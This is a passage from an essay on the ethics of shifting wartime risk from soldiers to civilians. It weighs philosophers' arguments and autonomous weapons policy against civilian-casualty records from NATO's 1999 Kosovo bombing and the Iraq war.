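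The objection about losing surprise rules out too much, because it would also rule out the phone warnings that Kasher and Yadlin require. Walzer's reply to the charge that "some risk" is vague is stronger. Kasher and Yadlin accept proportionality, which is no more precise, and anyone who accepts it also accepts that soldiers sometimes have to take extra risks. If shelling the building would kill ten civilians and this would be excessive, the soldiers must go in on foot or give up the attack.

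Kasher and Yadlin can avoid this problem because they count the reduced danger to soldiers as part of the military advantage, so the troops' safety helps to justify the ten deaths. The dispute is then about whether soldiers' safety should count as military advantage.

The American legal philosopher Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, rejected two arguments for giving soldiers' lives extra weight. One is that a soldier is a military asset as well as a human being, so a soldier's death harms the war effort in a way that a civilian's does not. Luban calls this double counting, because it adds the soldier's usefulness to the value of the soldier's life but does not do the same for anyone else, although a civilian may be a surgeon or the only parent of four children.

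The other argument is that keeping soldiers alive is a military necessity, because a public unwilling to accept casualties may stop supporting the war. Luban replies that a country's duty to fight justly would then shrink as its will to fight weakened. His reply applies directly to the governments in Shaw's theory. Their fear of losing public support may be justified, but it doesn't give the people being bombed a reason to accept the danger.

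Luban argues against giving soldiers' lives extra weight, but their safety can still matter without it. Few people would demand a precaution that would almost certainly kill five soldiers to save one civilian, and Walzer's acceptable range leaves room for that. Without the extra weight, soldiers' lives are still compared with civilians' lives, but the soldiers are also the ones doing the killing.

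### Killing without facing danger

All these writers assume that soldiers may kill enemy fighters and argue only about bystanders. The legal scholar Paul Kahn questioned that assumption in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). In the traditional view, soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other, even if neither is to blame for the war, because each threatens the other. Kahn argues that an army loses this justification when it can kill without being in any danger, so its use of force has to become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions. Police officers may shoot someone who poses a danger but may not bomb a house because a criminal is inside.

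If the argument from mutual danger applied to each shot, it would also forbid many killings by snipers and submarine crews, whose targets often cannot hit back. The danger must therefore be mutual across the war as a whole. A drone operator on another continent would then have the right to kill because infantry in the same army are in danger, and only a side with no soldiers in danger would lose that right. Even then, the enemy might strike back at that side's civilians, and it would be perverse if bombs on its cities gave its army back the right to kill.

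McMahan removes the paradox by denying that the right to kill in war ever came from mutual danger. He argues that people become legitimate targets through what they have done, such as fighting for an unjust cause. Someone defending a village against a massacre does no wrong by shooting the attackers from a safe place, and being in danger gives the attackers no right to shoot back. McMahan seems right about killing fighters, but Kahn's conclusion still matters for bystanders. Police accept much more danger than soldiers before they endanger a passer-by, and Kasher and Yadlin already require police standards wherever a state has effective control. Kahn gives a reason to extend those standards to an attacker who faces no danger.

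The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that a military acting justly has a duty to use remotely piloted drones when they can do the job without a significant loss of capability, including the ability to spare civilians. His reason is that commanders should not order their own people to run deadly risks that achieve nothing. An army that owns a bomb-disposal robot, for example, needs a good reason to send a technician instead.

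Given that condition, Strawser and Walzer hardly disagree about any single attack. If a crewed aircraft would see the people below more clearly, the drone does not do the job as well, and Strawser's duty to use it does not apply. If the drone sees at least as well, endangering a pilot does not help the civilians, so Walzer has no reason to demand it. Strawser's argument was about aircraft with a human operator, so whether autonomous weapons meet the condition is a separate question.

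They can still disagree about whether safer weapons make wars more likely. A post on the law and security site Lawfare calls it "hostage-taking" to refuse weapons that spare soldiers and civilians in order to keep political leaders cautious, and recommends pressuring the leaders directly. This is a good objection when a weapon spares both groups, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that protects only the soldiers, because giving up that weapon would not leave foreign civilians worse off in the fighting.

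### What the law leaves open

The laws of war have not settled the matter either. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee whether to investigate, partly because critics accused NATO of fighting a "zero casualty" war at civilians' expense. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* lists unresolved questions about proportionality, including how far a commander must expose his own forces to danger to limit harm to civilians. The committee proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, but doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give civilian injuries the same weight.

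Soldiers' risk may count as part of the military advantage in judging proportionality, as Kasher and Yadlin claim, and it also affects which precautions are feasible. The committee described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute". Drawing on the British military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers, it also wrote that a commander should choose the weapon likely to do the least incidental damage, but may take into account stocks of weapons, likely future needs, the timeliness of the attack and the risk to his own forces.

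### When the attacker is a machine

Replacing the soldier with a machine removes the risk to the soldier, at least at the moment of firing. Arkin's checkpoint example shows how much this changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an approaching car has a 20 per cent chance of holding a family of four. Firing at once would kill 0.8 civilians on average. Waiting a few seconds cuts the chance of a mistaken shot to 2 per cent, or 0.08 civilian deaths on average, but brings a 5 per cent chance that a bomb in the car kills the soldier or destroys the machine on guard.

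| Guard | Civilian deaths avoided by waiting, on average | Cost of waiting, on average | Cost per civilian spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soldier | 0.72 | 0.05 soldiers' deaths | 0.07 soldiers' deaths |
| A robot worth $100,000 | 0.72 | $5,000 | about $7,000 |

If a soldier is on guard, Walzer would probably say that the soldier should wait, while Kasher and Yadlin would probably say that the state may not demand this. If a robot is on guard, they no longer disagree, because there is no conscript to whom the state must justify the risk. A defence ministry that programmed the robot to fire at once would be valuing each civilian at less than $7,000. It could not excuse this by citing the need to protect its troops, unless the bomb could also reach troops behind the robot.

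Other reasons to fire early remain, and armies may come to rely on them more. One is the cost of the machine. Commanders may consider stocks and future needs, so an army with three robots left has some justification for firing early to protect one, especially if losing it means that a soldier stands guard next week. The argument is very weak for a cheap drone built to destroy itself anyway.

Speed is a more serious reason. A few seconds' delay in stopping an incoming missile may kill a ship's crew, but a delay in attacking a vehicle on a road usually just lets the target escape. In the second case, Walzer's limit, that soldiers need not endanger the mission, becomes a loophole, because a machine that waits too long fails in its mission. When no soldier's life is at risk, the importance of that particular target has to justify the risk to civilians. The law makes allowances for people who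 decide in a hurry with poor information, but an engineer or officer who sets a weapon's firing threshold weeks earlier has a much weaker claim to them.

Lost communications are the hardest case. If jamming cuts the link, a remote operator cannot check the target, and the army may argue that verification was not feasible. But someone chose to send a weapon that might lose contact, and chose whether it would then fire or hold back. In the ICRC's view, the duty of precautions may require a different weapon, which may need an operator closer to the front, within range of enemy fire. Force protection is therefore a reason when the army chooses its weapon, even though it no longer is at the moment of firing, so Walzer's question about how much risk soldiers should accept still applies.

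### The treaty talks of 2026

The Red Cross and the United Nations want to settle part of this by treaty. On 25 August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line". They asked states to start negotiations in November on a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, repeated the case for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in December. Such a ban would take the checkpoint decision away from the robot, ruling out both the $7,000 calculation and the patient robot that Arkin hopes for.

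States met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to review the treaty on conventional weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must also respect states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

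The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a commentator who wants a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

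States will therefore draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 before deciding whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It reported that Spoljaric told the UN Security Council three days later that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control.

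Løvold expects that states serious about binding rules will have to negotiate them in another forum where Russia and the United States have no veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the treaty they produced.

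## The record from Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, from 24 March to 10 June, and the enemy killed none of its soldiers. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, the larger part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of Kosovo's people were ethnic Albanians. Yugoslav forces were fighting a rebel group there, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), and committing atrocities against Albanian civilians. NATO began bombing after peace talks failed and stopped when the Yugoslav government agreed to pull its forces out of the province. NATO lost two aircraft and recovered both pilots. If keeping soldiers safe endangers foreign civilians, the effect should be easiest to find here, because NATO's soldiers were almost perfectly protected. However, the evidence concerns crewed aircraft and some cruise missiles, and people chose the targets.

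### How many civilians NATO killed

NATO published no estimate of civilian deaths. The most careful early count came from Human Rights Watch, a campaign group. During the war, its researchers built a chronological database of reported attacks from military sources, Yugoslav media and the Western press. In August 1999 a team spent twenty days in Serbia and Montenegro, interviewing witnesses, examining bomb damage and comparing Yugoslav damage surveys with NATO's statements. The group confirmed 90 incidents in which civilians died, and had inspected the sites of 42 of them. It excluded eight others because it could not verify them or because the dead turned out to be soldiers or paramilitaries. It had the name of every victim in 69 of the 90 incidents.

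Between 488 and 527 civilians died in 90 incidents. Nearly two-thirds of them died in 12 incidents that each killed at least ten. The other 78 incidents killed a little over two civilians each on average.

Neither side's public claims match this count. American officials, including the defence secretary, spoke of 20 to 30 incidents in the whole war. The Yugoslav government claimed from 1,200 to 5,000 deaths, although its own detailed publication, *NATO Crimes in Yugoslavia*, documented only about 495. The government also blamed NATO for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch found that bombs had killed about 19 prisoners there on 21 May, and that guards and security forces had then executed at least 76 more.

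Later work has changed the total only slightly. The Humanitarian Law Center (2026), a Belgrade organisation that documents war deaths by name with its sister organisation in Kosovo, had counted 450 civilians killed by NATO as of March 2026. Of these, 217 were Albanians, so nearly half came from the population NATO had gone to war to protect. The list leaves out later victims. According to press reports, unexploded cluster bomblets and landmines had killed another 54 people in Kosovo by March 2000.

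The same list has 275 Yugoslav soldiers and police killed by NATO, the same number that the Yugoslav government gave in 2000, according to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Demystifying "NATO Aggression and the Fight Against Shiptar Terrorists"*. NATO thus killed about 1.6 civilians for every Yugoslav soldier or police officer, which undercuts Shaw's view that it killed more fighters than civilians in Kosovo. His figure for fighters may include men killed by the KLA. In *Human losses during the NATO bombing* (2012), the Humanitarian Law Center attributed the deaths of 488 soldiers and police during those 78 days to fighting with the KLA, which lost 1,125 members. Kosovo fits Shaw's theory well on that point, because nearly all those who died fighting on NATO's side were local fighters.

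### Deaths per sortie and per bomb

NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties (flights sent out to attack) and released 23,614 bombs and missiles during the campaign, according to NATO figures obtained by the committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor. About 500 civilians were killed, or one for every 21 strike sorties and one for every 47 munitions. There was one deadly incident per 116 strike sorties, with an average of 5.6 deaths in each. But several aircraft often joined in one attack, so more than one attack in 116 killed civilians.

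The average also combines regions that differed greatly. Air Force Magazine (2000) reported that NATO flew about 3,000 of the strike sorties over Kosovo itself, and Human Rights Watch broke down its count of the dead by region.

| | Strike sorties | Civilians killed | Sorties per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | about 3,000 | 278–317 | about 10 |
| Rest of Serbia, and Montenegro | about 7,500 | 209 | about 36 |
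| Whole campaign | 10,484 | about 500 | about 21 |

A strike sortie over Kosovo was more than three times as deadly for civilians as one elsewhere. Over the rest of Serbia, crews mostly attacked buildings, bridges and other fixed targets that planners had studied beforehand. Over Kosovo, many crews searched for military vehicles on roads that refugees were also using. If flying high increased civilian deaths, it probably did so mainly over Kosovo, where crews had to identify what they saw.

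### The 15,000-foot rule

NATO at first ordered its aircraft to stay above 15,000 feet, about 4.6 kilometres, out of range of most Yugoslav anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Critics said that crews could not tell soldiers from civilians at that height. NATO officials in Brussels told Amnesty International that a crew at 15,000 feet could check that a target was the one in its plan, but could not see whether civilians had moved close to it (Amnesty International, *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*, 2000).

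The clearest example is the attack near the town of Djakovica on 14 April. Pilots saw a line of burning villages that morning and concluded that Yugoslav forces were working their way through them. At about 11.10 an F-16 bombed the first of three dark green vehicles near the newest fire, and another F-16 bombed large vehicles in a nearby courtyard. A third aircraft then found more than 100 vehicles on the road south-east of the town. The first twenty looked alike and were evenly spaced, like a military column, and at 12.19 the bombing resumed. After about twenty minutes the operations centre in Italy pointed out that Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. NATO suspended the attack at about 13.00, and crews with binoculars in slower aircraft saw what might be civilian vehicles in the line. The bombing killed some 70 to 75 people, mostly Albanian refugees travelling with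 tractors and carts.

NATO maintained that military vehicles were also in the convoy. Survivors who spoke to Amnesty had seen none, though other witnesses recalled army vehicles mixing with refugees. Daniel Leaf, the American general who presented NATO's findings, conceded that the cockpit video seemed to show tractors when viewed on a large screen. The pilots insisted that the vehicles had looked military to the naked eye at attack height. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air war, later said his pilots had asked to send spotters down to 5,000 feet and attackers to 8,000, accepting a much higher risk, because "none of us want to hit a tractor full of refugees again".

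These pilots were asking for roughly what Walzer says soldiers owe civilians. NATO relaxed the height rule in the second half of the campaign, and some aircraft flew as low as about 6,000 feet. It also told crews to confirm that no civilians were near a target they had found in flight, and not to attack military vehicles travelling among civilian ones. The enemy still killed no NATO airman. The original rule may have been more cautious than necessary, or weeks of bombing may have made the lower altitudes safer.

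It is harder to show that the change saved civilians. Human Rights Watch found that deadly incidents per strike stayed fairly constant throughout the war, although it could not sort them by altitude. Some of the worst incidents came after Djakovica. At about 23.30 on 13 May, NATO bombed what it took for a military camp at the village of Koriša, killing between 77 and 87 displaced Albanians. A NATO general said that a pilot could not have seen people asleep inside a building. Some evidence suggests that Yugoslav forces had put the Albanians there as human shields.

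Human Rights Watch concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether the altitude of NATO's aircraft had contributed to the deaths on Kosovo's roads. The ICTY committee thought that the aircrews in the Djakovica attack could have benefited from a closer look, but found no recklessness that would justify criminal charges. It considered flying above the enemy's air defences lawful, and judged that modern technology had allowed NATO to distinguish military targets from civilians "in the vast majority of cases". The committee worked from public documents and did not speak to anyone who had directed or flown the missions. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about particular incidents, NATO gave only general answers.

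Even so, the height rule probably explains only a minority of the deaths. About a seventh of the victims died at Djakovica. Including other attacks on traffic in Kosovo would raise the share, but many of the remaining victims died in attacks on buildings or bridges that NATO had selected in advance, or from bombs that missed.

### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April a NATO crew released a guided bomb from many miles away at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, in southern Serbia. One of the crew steered it by watching a five-inch screen. While the bomb was in flight, a passenger train ran onto the bridge, and the bomb hit it. The crew circled back and aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge. Smoke hid the train, which had slid forward, and the second bomb hit it too. The two strikes killed at least ten people.

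General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the crew had less than a second to react to the train, and showed a video to prove it. The video turned out to run at about three times real speed. The ICTY committee put the time at less than seven or eight seconds, still very little for someone in a fast aircraft under threat. Its members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless. Amnesty argued that the crew should have stopped after the first bomb, and that an aircraft could have flown over the line beforehand to look for trains.

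The Grdelica strike illustrates the effects of distance better than those of altitude. A person steered the weapon almost until it struck, but according to Clark could no longer divert it once the train appeared. The decision that mattered came before release, when nobody had checked the track. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon faces the same difficulty over a much longer period.

NATO could have prevented some deaths with little or no extra danger to its crews. On 30 May it bombed a bridge in the town of Varvarin in the middle of the day and killed at least eleven people. Short then ordered pilots not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. Human Rights Watch saw no evidence that the time of day had made any difference to destroying the bridge. Cluster bombs, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, killed between 90 and 150 civilians.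 The United States stopped using them in mid-May, after one attack hit the city of Niš, but Britain kept using them.

NATO most clearly traded civilians' safety for that of its aircrew by not warning civilians of attacks. NATO officials told Amnesty that this was general policy, because a warning might endanger the attacking crew. Amnesty noted that this reason could not explain the lack of warnings before strikes by cruise missiles, which have no crew.

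### What precision did and did not achieve

On 2 June an American general announced that 99.6 per cent of some 20,000 bombs had hit their targets. Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst, pointed out that the general had counted only a handful of notorious incidents as misses. NATO officials later told Amnesty that about 70 per cent of the precision-guided weapons had struck the intended point, and according to Cordesman only about a third of all the weapons were precision-guided.

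Belgrade is the simplest test of the claim that precision spares civilians, because NATO used only guided weapons there. Human Rights Watch found six deadly incidents in the city, and no other city had more. According to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Silence for 756 Victims of NATO Bombings* (2025), 21 civilians died in Belgrade and 14 in Niš, where cluster bombs caused many of the deaths. It is impossible to say whether Belgrade was more or less dangerous per attack without knowing how many bombs NATO dropped on each city.

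In two NATO attacks on Belgrade, the weapons' guidance worked, and people died because of what planners had chosen to hit. Early on 23 April, NATO deliberately bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television while technicians were working inside, killing sixteen people. NATO described the station as both part of the military communications network and a propaganda organ. Broadcasts resumed about three hours later. On 7 May, NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. An American intelligence officer had tried to locate a Yugoslav military procurement office from its street address and picked the wrong building. Reviewers missed the mistake because they checked the coordinates against databases that did not have the embassy's correct location.

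Late in the war, as guided weapons ran short, B-1 and B-52 bombers dropped large numbers of unguided bombs on western and southern Kosovo. Human Rights Watch found that this brought no increase in civilian deaths, but that does not show the bombing was safe for civilians, because hardly anyone was left there. *The Kosovo Report* of the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an inquiry set up after the war, estimated that over 90 per cent of Kosovo's Albanians had left their homes by the end. Yugoslav forces had driven most of them out.

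Guided and unguided weapons cannot be compared directly because Human Rights Watch could identify the weapon in only 28 of the 90 incidents. Of these, 21 involved guided weapons and seven involved cluster bombs. Guided weapons were used mostly against well-documented targets in cities, so their large share does not mean that they were more dangerous.

### Which alternative to compare it with

NATO's high-altitude campaign may have directly killed some tens more civilians than a lower-altitude one would have, most of them on Kosovo's roads. Flying high also harmed civilians indirectly. NATO officials denied that it had killed more civilians but admitted that it had made the bombing less effective. An A-10 pilot who flew 28 missions over Kosovo described in NDU Press (2019) how hard it was to find Serbian armour from above 10,000 feet. The air force chief of staff, Michael Ryan, said that air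 power could not directly stop house-to-house "thuggery and ethnic cleansing" (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

That violence killed far more civilians than the bombs did. Ball, Betts and colleagues (2002), in *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo, March–June 1999*, estimated that 10,356 Kosovo Albanians were victims of killings, with a margin of error from about 9,000 to 12,100. They had 4,400 distinct names from four sources and used the overlap between the sources to estimate the number of unrecorded deaths. If several independent lists mostly repeat the same names, few deaths are missing from all of them. The Humanitarian Law Center's name-by-name count was lower. In 2012 it had 6,511 Albanian civilians dead or missing for the same months, 220 of them killed by NATO. Even with the KLA's combat losses added, this count falls below the statistical range, so the 2002 estimate was probably too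 high. On the lower figure, Yugoslav forces still killed about 14 Albanian civilians for every civilian of any nationality killed by NATO.

How NATO's war compares with no war depends on whether the bombing set off those killings. Ball and colleagues tested whether air strikes caused them locally. Strikes came just before or during the peak in killings in only three of Kosovo's 29 municipalities. In 20, they came only after the peak or not at all. Killings surged in early April while bad weather kept most aircraft away, and fell almost to nothing on 6 and 7 April, when Yugoslavia declared an Easter ceasefire. This is good evidence that Yugoslav forces were running a campaign of their own. It cannot show whether they would have run it without a war, because the bombing of Yugoslavia as a whole began on 24 March and the killings soared within days.

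The Independent International Commission on Kosovo estimated that about 1,000 civilians had died between February and September 1998. It held the Yugoslav government responsible for the expulsions, but thought that the bombing and the withdrawal of international monitors had made them feasible. If the killing would otherwise have continued at its 1998 pace, the bombing helped make a larger disaster possible, but if the government would have expelled the Albanians anyway, NATO eventually stopped the expulsions and let the refugees return.

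A ground war might have protected Kosovo Albanians sooner, but it would have meant fighting about 40,000 Yugoslav troops, and nobody can say how many civilians would have died in the fighting. NATO could not have launched one in March because it had not assembled the soldiers. As the bombing began, President Clinton ruled out sending ground troops to fight, and other NATO governments agreed. In Levy's terms, NATO protected its soldiers by holding back. Most of the danger fell on Albanians whom NATO's bombs never touched. NATO planners estimated that an invasion could start in early September if governments gave the order in the first week of June. By that week, Yugoslavia was accepting terms, and the worst waves of killing had ended at least six weeks earlier.

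## The record from Iraq, 2003 to 2019

NATO had no ground troops fighting in Kosovo, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 with about 350,000 troops, many of whom came within range of Iraqi guns before Baghdad fell on 9 April. American forces left in 2011 and returned in 2014 to fight Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. They then fought mostly from the air, while Iraqis, Kurds and Syrians did most of the fighting on the ground. Iraq therefore allows a rough comparison between a war that exposed American soldiers to enemy fire and one that mostly did not, although nobody collected the figures for that purpose. People chose the targets throughout, except those of a few anti-tank weapons in 2003.

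### The invasion: planned strikes and hurried ones

Three Human Rights Watch researchers spent about a month in Iraq from the end of April 2003, visiting ten cities to investigate how civilians had died. They inspected bomb damage, read hospital records and interviewed survivors and soldiers, and their findings appear in *Off Target* (2003). They did not try to count all the dead.

American and British forces dropped 29,199 bombs. Nearly two-thirds were guided, compared with about a third over Yugoslavia. Preplanned strikes on fixed targets, mostly government and military buildings, apparently killed few civilians. Months before the war, planners had estimated the likely civilian deaths at each site with a computer model, which also helped them choose the weapon, fuse, angle of attack and time of day. They took the 24 to 28 riskiest targets to President Bush, and crews hit 20 of them. The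 public had no access to most of the sites. Crews also did better against moving targets than in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch knew of only one civilian vehicle that aircraft had attacked by mistake, though Iraq's roads were not full of expelled families as Kosovo's had been.

American aircraft attacked Iraq's leaders fifty times at short notice and killed none of them. Four of those strikes killed 42 civilians. Intelligence officers found some of the targets by intercepting Thuraya satellite phones. The phones' GPS chips located callers only to within 100 metres, and a circle of that radius covers more than four football pitches.

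On 7 April 2003 a B-1 bomber dropped four satellite-guided bombs on a house in the Mansur district of Baghdad, reportedly because of an intercepted phone signal. Half of all bombs of this type land within 13 metres of the aim point, a circle of about 530 square metres. The phone could have been anywhere in an area 59 times as large. The bombs hit the chosen house and killed about 18 civilians. Residents saw no sign that Saddam Hussein had been there. Commanders praised the speed of the operation, which took 45 minutes from tip to explosion, but a defence official told Human Rights Watch that this had left too little time to estimate civilian harm properly. The failures did not lead anyone to stop the strikes. An official at Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, called the system for checking results "broken".

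Commanders hurried these strikes because the leaders they were targeting could move, and they would have the same reason to fire early if they used autonomous weapons. The crews' safety had little to do with the deaths. More accurate guidance would not have prevented them either. An autonomous weapon sent to the same address would have done the same damage unless its sensors could recognise the targeted leader.

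### Rockets fired to protect troops

Ground forces did far more harm than air forces. American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions containing nearly two million small explosives, called submunitions, and Human Rights Watch estimates that these killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. The US Air Force had mostly stopped using cluster munitions in populated areas, but the Army fired them into residential districts across the country. A standard volley of six rockets scattered 3,864 submunitions over a one-kilometre radius. At the reported failure rate of 16 per cent, about 600 of them would have been left unexploded. On 31 March 2003, a cluster attack on Nadir, a poor district of Hilla, killed 38 civilians and injured 156, according to local elders.

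American gunners fired cluster munitions mainly to protect their own forces. They used them chiefly to silence Iraqi mortars and artillery, and accepted a radar reading as sufficient evidence of a target. The radar could trace a shell to its firing point but could not detect whether families lived there, so Army lawyers who reviewed the strikes had to rely on pre-war population figures. Gunners also spread submunitions along the routes of American helicopters in case Iraqi soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles were hiding there, sometimes when no one had seen any. Philosophers had been unable to give officers a standard for weighing danger to their own side against civilian lives, and Colonel Cayce, the lead lawyer of the Third Infantry Division, described this weighing as a gut judgement: "There's no standard that says one U.S. life equals X civilian lives."

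The case for calling this risk transfer is strong, because other forces in the same war operated differently. British gunners needed an observer or a drone's camera to confirm that no civilians were present, though they still caused dozens of casualties in Basra because they too fired cluster munitions into a city. The US Marines also fired cluster munitions, but they did not have these rockets and relied on artillery, aircraft and possibly some Army missile support. Army officers replied that the cluster rocket was the only rocket they had for long range, and that they would often have preferred one with a single warhead. So part of the danger to civilians came from purchasing decisions made years before the fighting.

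Two anti-tank weapons used in 2003 came much closer to autonomy. American howitzers fired 121 SADARM shells, and aircraft dropped 88 CBU-105 bombs. Both release small munitions whose sensors search the ground for armoured vehicles and direct an attack at any they detect. Nobody picks the individual vehicle, so both seem to meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Third Infantry Division was delighted with SADARM's accuracy against armour, while Human Rights Watch wanted more research before judging its effects on civilians. Because so few were used, and against tanks, they provide almost no evidence about autonomous weapons aimed at things that civilians also use.

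### What Iraq Body Count recorded

Iraq Body Count is a non-governmental project that has recorded violent civilian deaths since the invasion. Its staff and volunteers search the English-language output of more than 200 news outlets, including dozens of Arabic outlets that publish in translation, and check the results against records from hospitals, morgues, officials and aid groups. They add a death only if the reports give the number killed and describe the time and place well enough to avoid counting it twice. The total is a minimum because some deaths were never reported or recorded.

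*Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2011) analysed 92,614 deaths from the first five years of the war. It attributed 12 per cent (11,516) to the American-led Coalition, 11 per cent to insurgents attacking Coalition targets, 2 per cent to crossfire and 74 per cent to "unknown perpetrators". The Coalition's share was 52 per cent in the first year, when nearly two-thirds of the deaths attributed to it occurred.

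The study classes attackers as unknown if they looked like civilians and struck at civilians with no military target nearby, as death squads and suicide bombers in markets did. Uniforms and aircraft usually identify the Coalition, so the large unknown group does not mean that Americans might have committed three-quarters of the killings. The group probably includes many killings by insurgents, because the study counts attackers as insurgents only when they attack the Coalition or its Iraqi partners.

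The unknown group also makes the Coalition's share of deaths a poor measure of Coalition conduct. That share falls whenever death squads kill more people, even if American troops' behavior does not change. Nor does it show who was responsible for the disorder in which the death squads operated. Shaw would count some of those deaths as indirect results of the invasion, but the database records only the direct perpetrators, so it cannot settle that argument.

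To link deaths to weapons, the researchers used only events that lasted no more than two days, which left 60,481 deaths in 14,196 events. The Coalition killed 3,990 civilians in these events, 2,384 of them (60 per cent) in air attacks without ground fire. The 3,990 deaths are only about a third of those attributed to the Coalition. Most of the others occurred in long battles, such as the two for Fallujah, or appear only in summary counts. The 60 per cent figure therefore does not conflict with Human Rights Watch's conclusion from hospital records that ground fighting caused the vast majority of deaths during the invasion.

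Coalition bombings that killed civilians killed an average of 17. Coalition gunfire killed two per deadly event, and unknown suicide bombers attacking civilians killed 19. The earlier study of the same events, summarised in Iraq Body Count's *The Weapons That Kill Civilians* (2009), also gave 17 for air attacks, including those combined with ground fire. The average in Kosovo was 5.6, although part of the difference may be due to journalists in Iraq missing bombs that killed one or two people. The database excluded bombs that killed no civilians, and the US Air Force had published only partial figures on its strikes when Hicks and colleagues wrote, so these data can't show how often bombings killed civilians or how many civilians died per attack.

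### What a share of women and children can prove

In the 2011 study, women and children made up 69 per cent of those killed in Coalition air attacks whom news reports identified as men, women or children. The share was 31 per cent for Coalition gunfire and 2 per cent for insurgent gunfire.

Nearly half of Iraqis were under 18 at the time, so women and children made up roughly three-quarters of the population. Their 69 per cent share of the civilians killed by bombs is close to what we would expect if the bombs killed whoever was at home. Soldiers with rifles killed mostly men, either because they could tell people apart or because mostly men were out on the streets. These patterns are fairly good evidence that the civilians killed by bombs were largely families indoors, whom the crews probably could not see.

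The share of women and children among the civilians killed is not evidence that the bombing was careless or illegal. It leaves out fighters, so a strike that killed ten fighters and one girl would score 100 per cent, while a strike that killed thirty labourers on a road would score zero. It also leaves out every bomb that killed no civilians. The reports gave the necessary details for only about 690 of the 2,384 people killed from the air. If all the others were men, the true share would be 20 per cent. That is very unlikely, but journalists may well mention a dead child more readily than a dead man, which would inflate the reported share. Hicks and colleagues therefore trust the differences between weapons more than the percentages themselves.

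Comparing the Coalition with the insurgents is harder still. Coalition soldiers wore uniforms, while insurgents dressed as civilians and often fought from among them, which shifted some of the insurgents' danger onto their neighbours. The weaker side also transfers risk, and in Iraq this made Coalition mistakes more likely. The insurgents' low score also reflects their choice of targets, because the study counts ordinary police officers, nearly all of whom were men, as civilians.

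### Checkpoints, convoys and the rules for opening fire

In *Protecting Civilians or Soldiers*, the political scientist Thomas Smith argued that civilian deaths on the ground followed from a deliberate way of fighting. American commanders relied on heavy firepower and put their own troops' safety first, which Smith thought lowered soldiers' threshold for firing and in many cases moved risk from soldiers to civilians. He argued that aggressive tactics made up for a shortage of soldiers, especially in areas the army had labelled hostile. In his view, American officers had also begun to interpret the law according to how much danger they felt they were in, which weakened the rule of proportionality.

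The written rules were stricter than the orders some troops reported. Every soldier carried a card that required "reasonable certainty" that a target was military before firing. Junior soldiers who drove into Baghdad on 7 April 2003 told Human Rights Watch that their immediate superiors had told them to assume that all targets were hostile. Their commander, Colonel David Perkins, denied giving such an order and suggested that some had misunderstood him. Near the town of Shatra, Marines were ordered to "shoot anything that moves" during a day-long ambush. The fear behind these orders was reasonable, because Iraqi fighters were driving taxis, wearing civilian clothes and sometimes pushing women and children in front of them.

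For years after the invasion, Coalition troops ran checkpoints and convoys, and shot drivers who came too close or failed to stop. Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*, writes that at one point they were killing or wounding an average of one civilian a day at checkpoints. Poorly marked checkpoints and a lack of interpreters contributed. In the short events that Hicks and colleagues studied, Coalition gunfire killed 987 civilians. Deaths peaked during the invasion, with a lower, longer peak from mid-2006 to mid-2007. Hicks and colleagues found no significant decline over the five years, although others had reported that the army fixed the checkpoint problems and that deaths fell as a result. The finding fits Levy's view that even the surge ended by transferring risk to civilians.

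Many soldiers thought the rules put too much of the risk on them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) discusses Marines who could not get supporting fire, or permission to shoot insurgents planting bombs, because civilians might die. Both requests would have been acceptable under the traditional ethics of war, and critics thought the later rules in Iraq and Afghanistan asked too much of the troops. Rules that provoke this complaint probably move some risk back to soldiers, but the complaints don't show how much.

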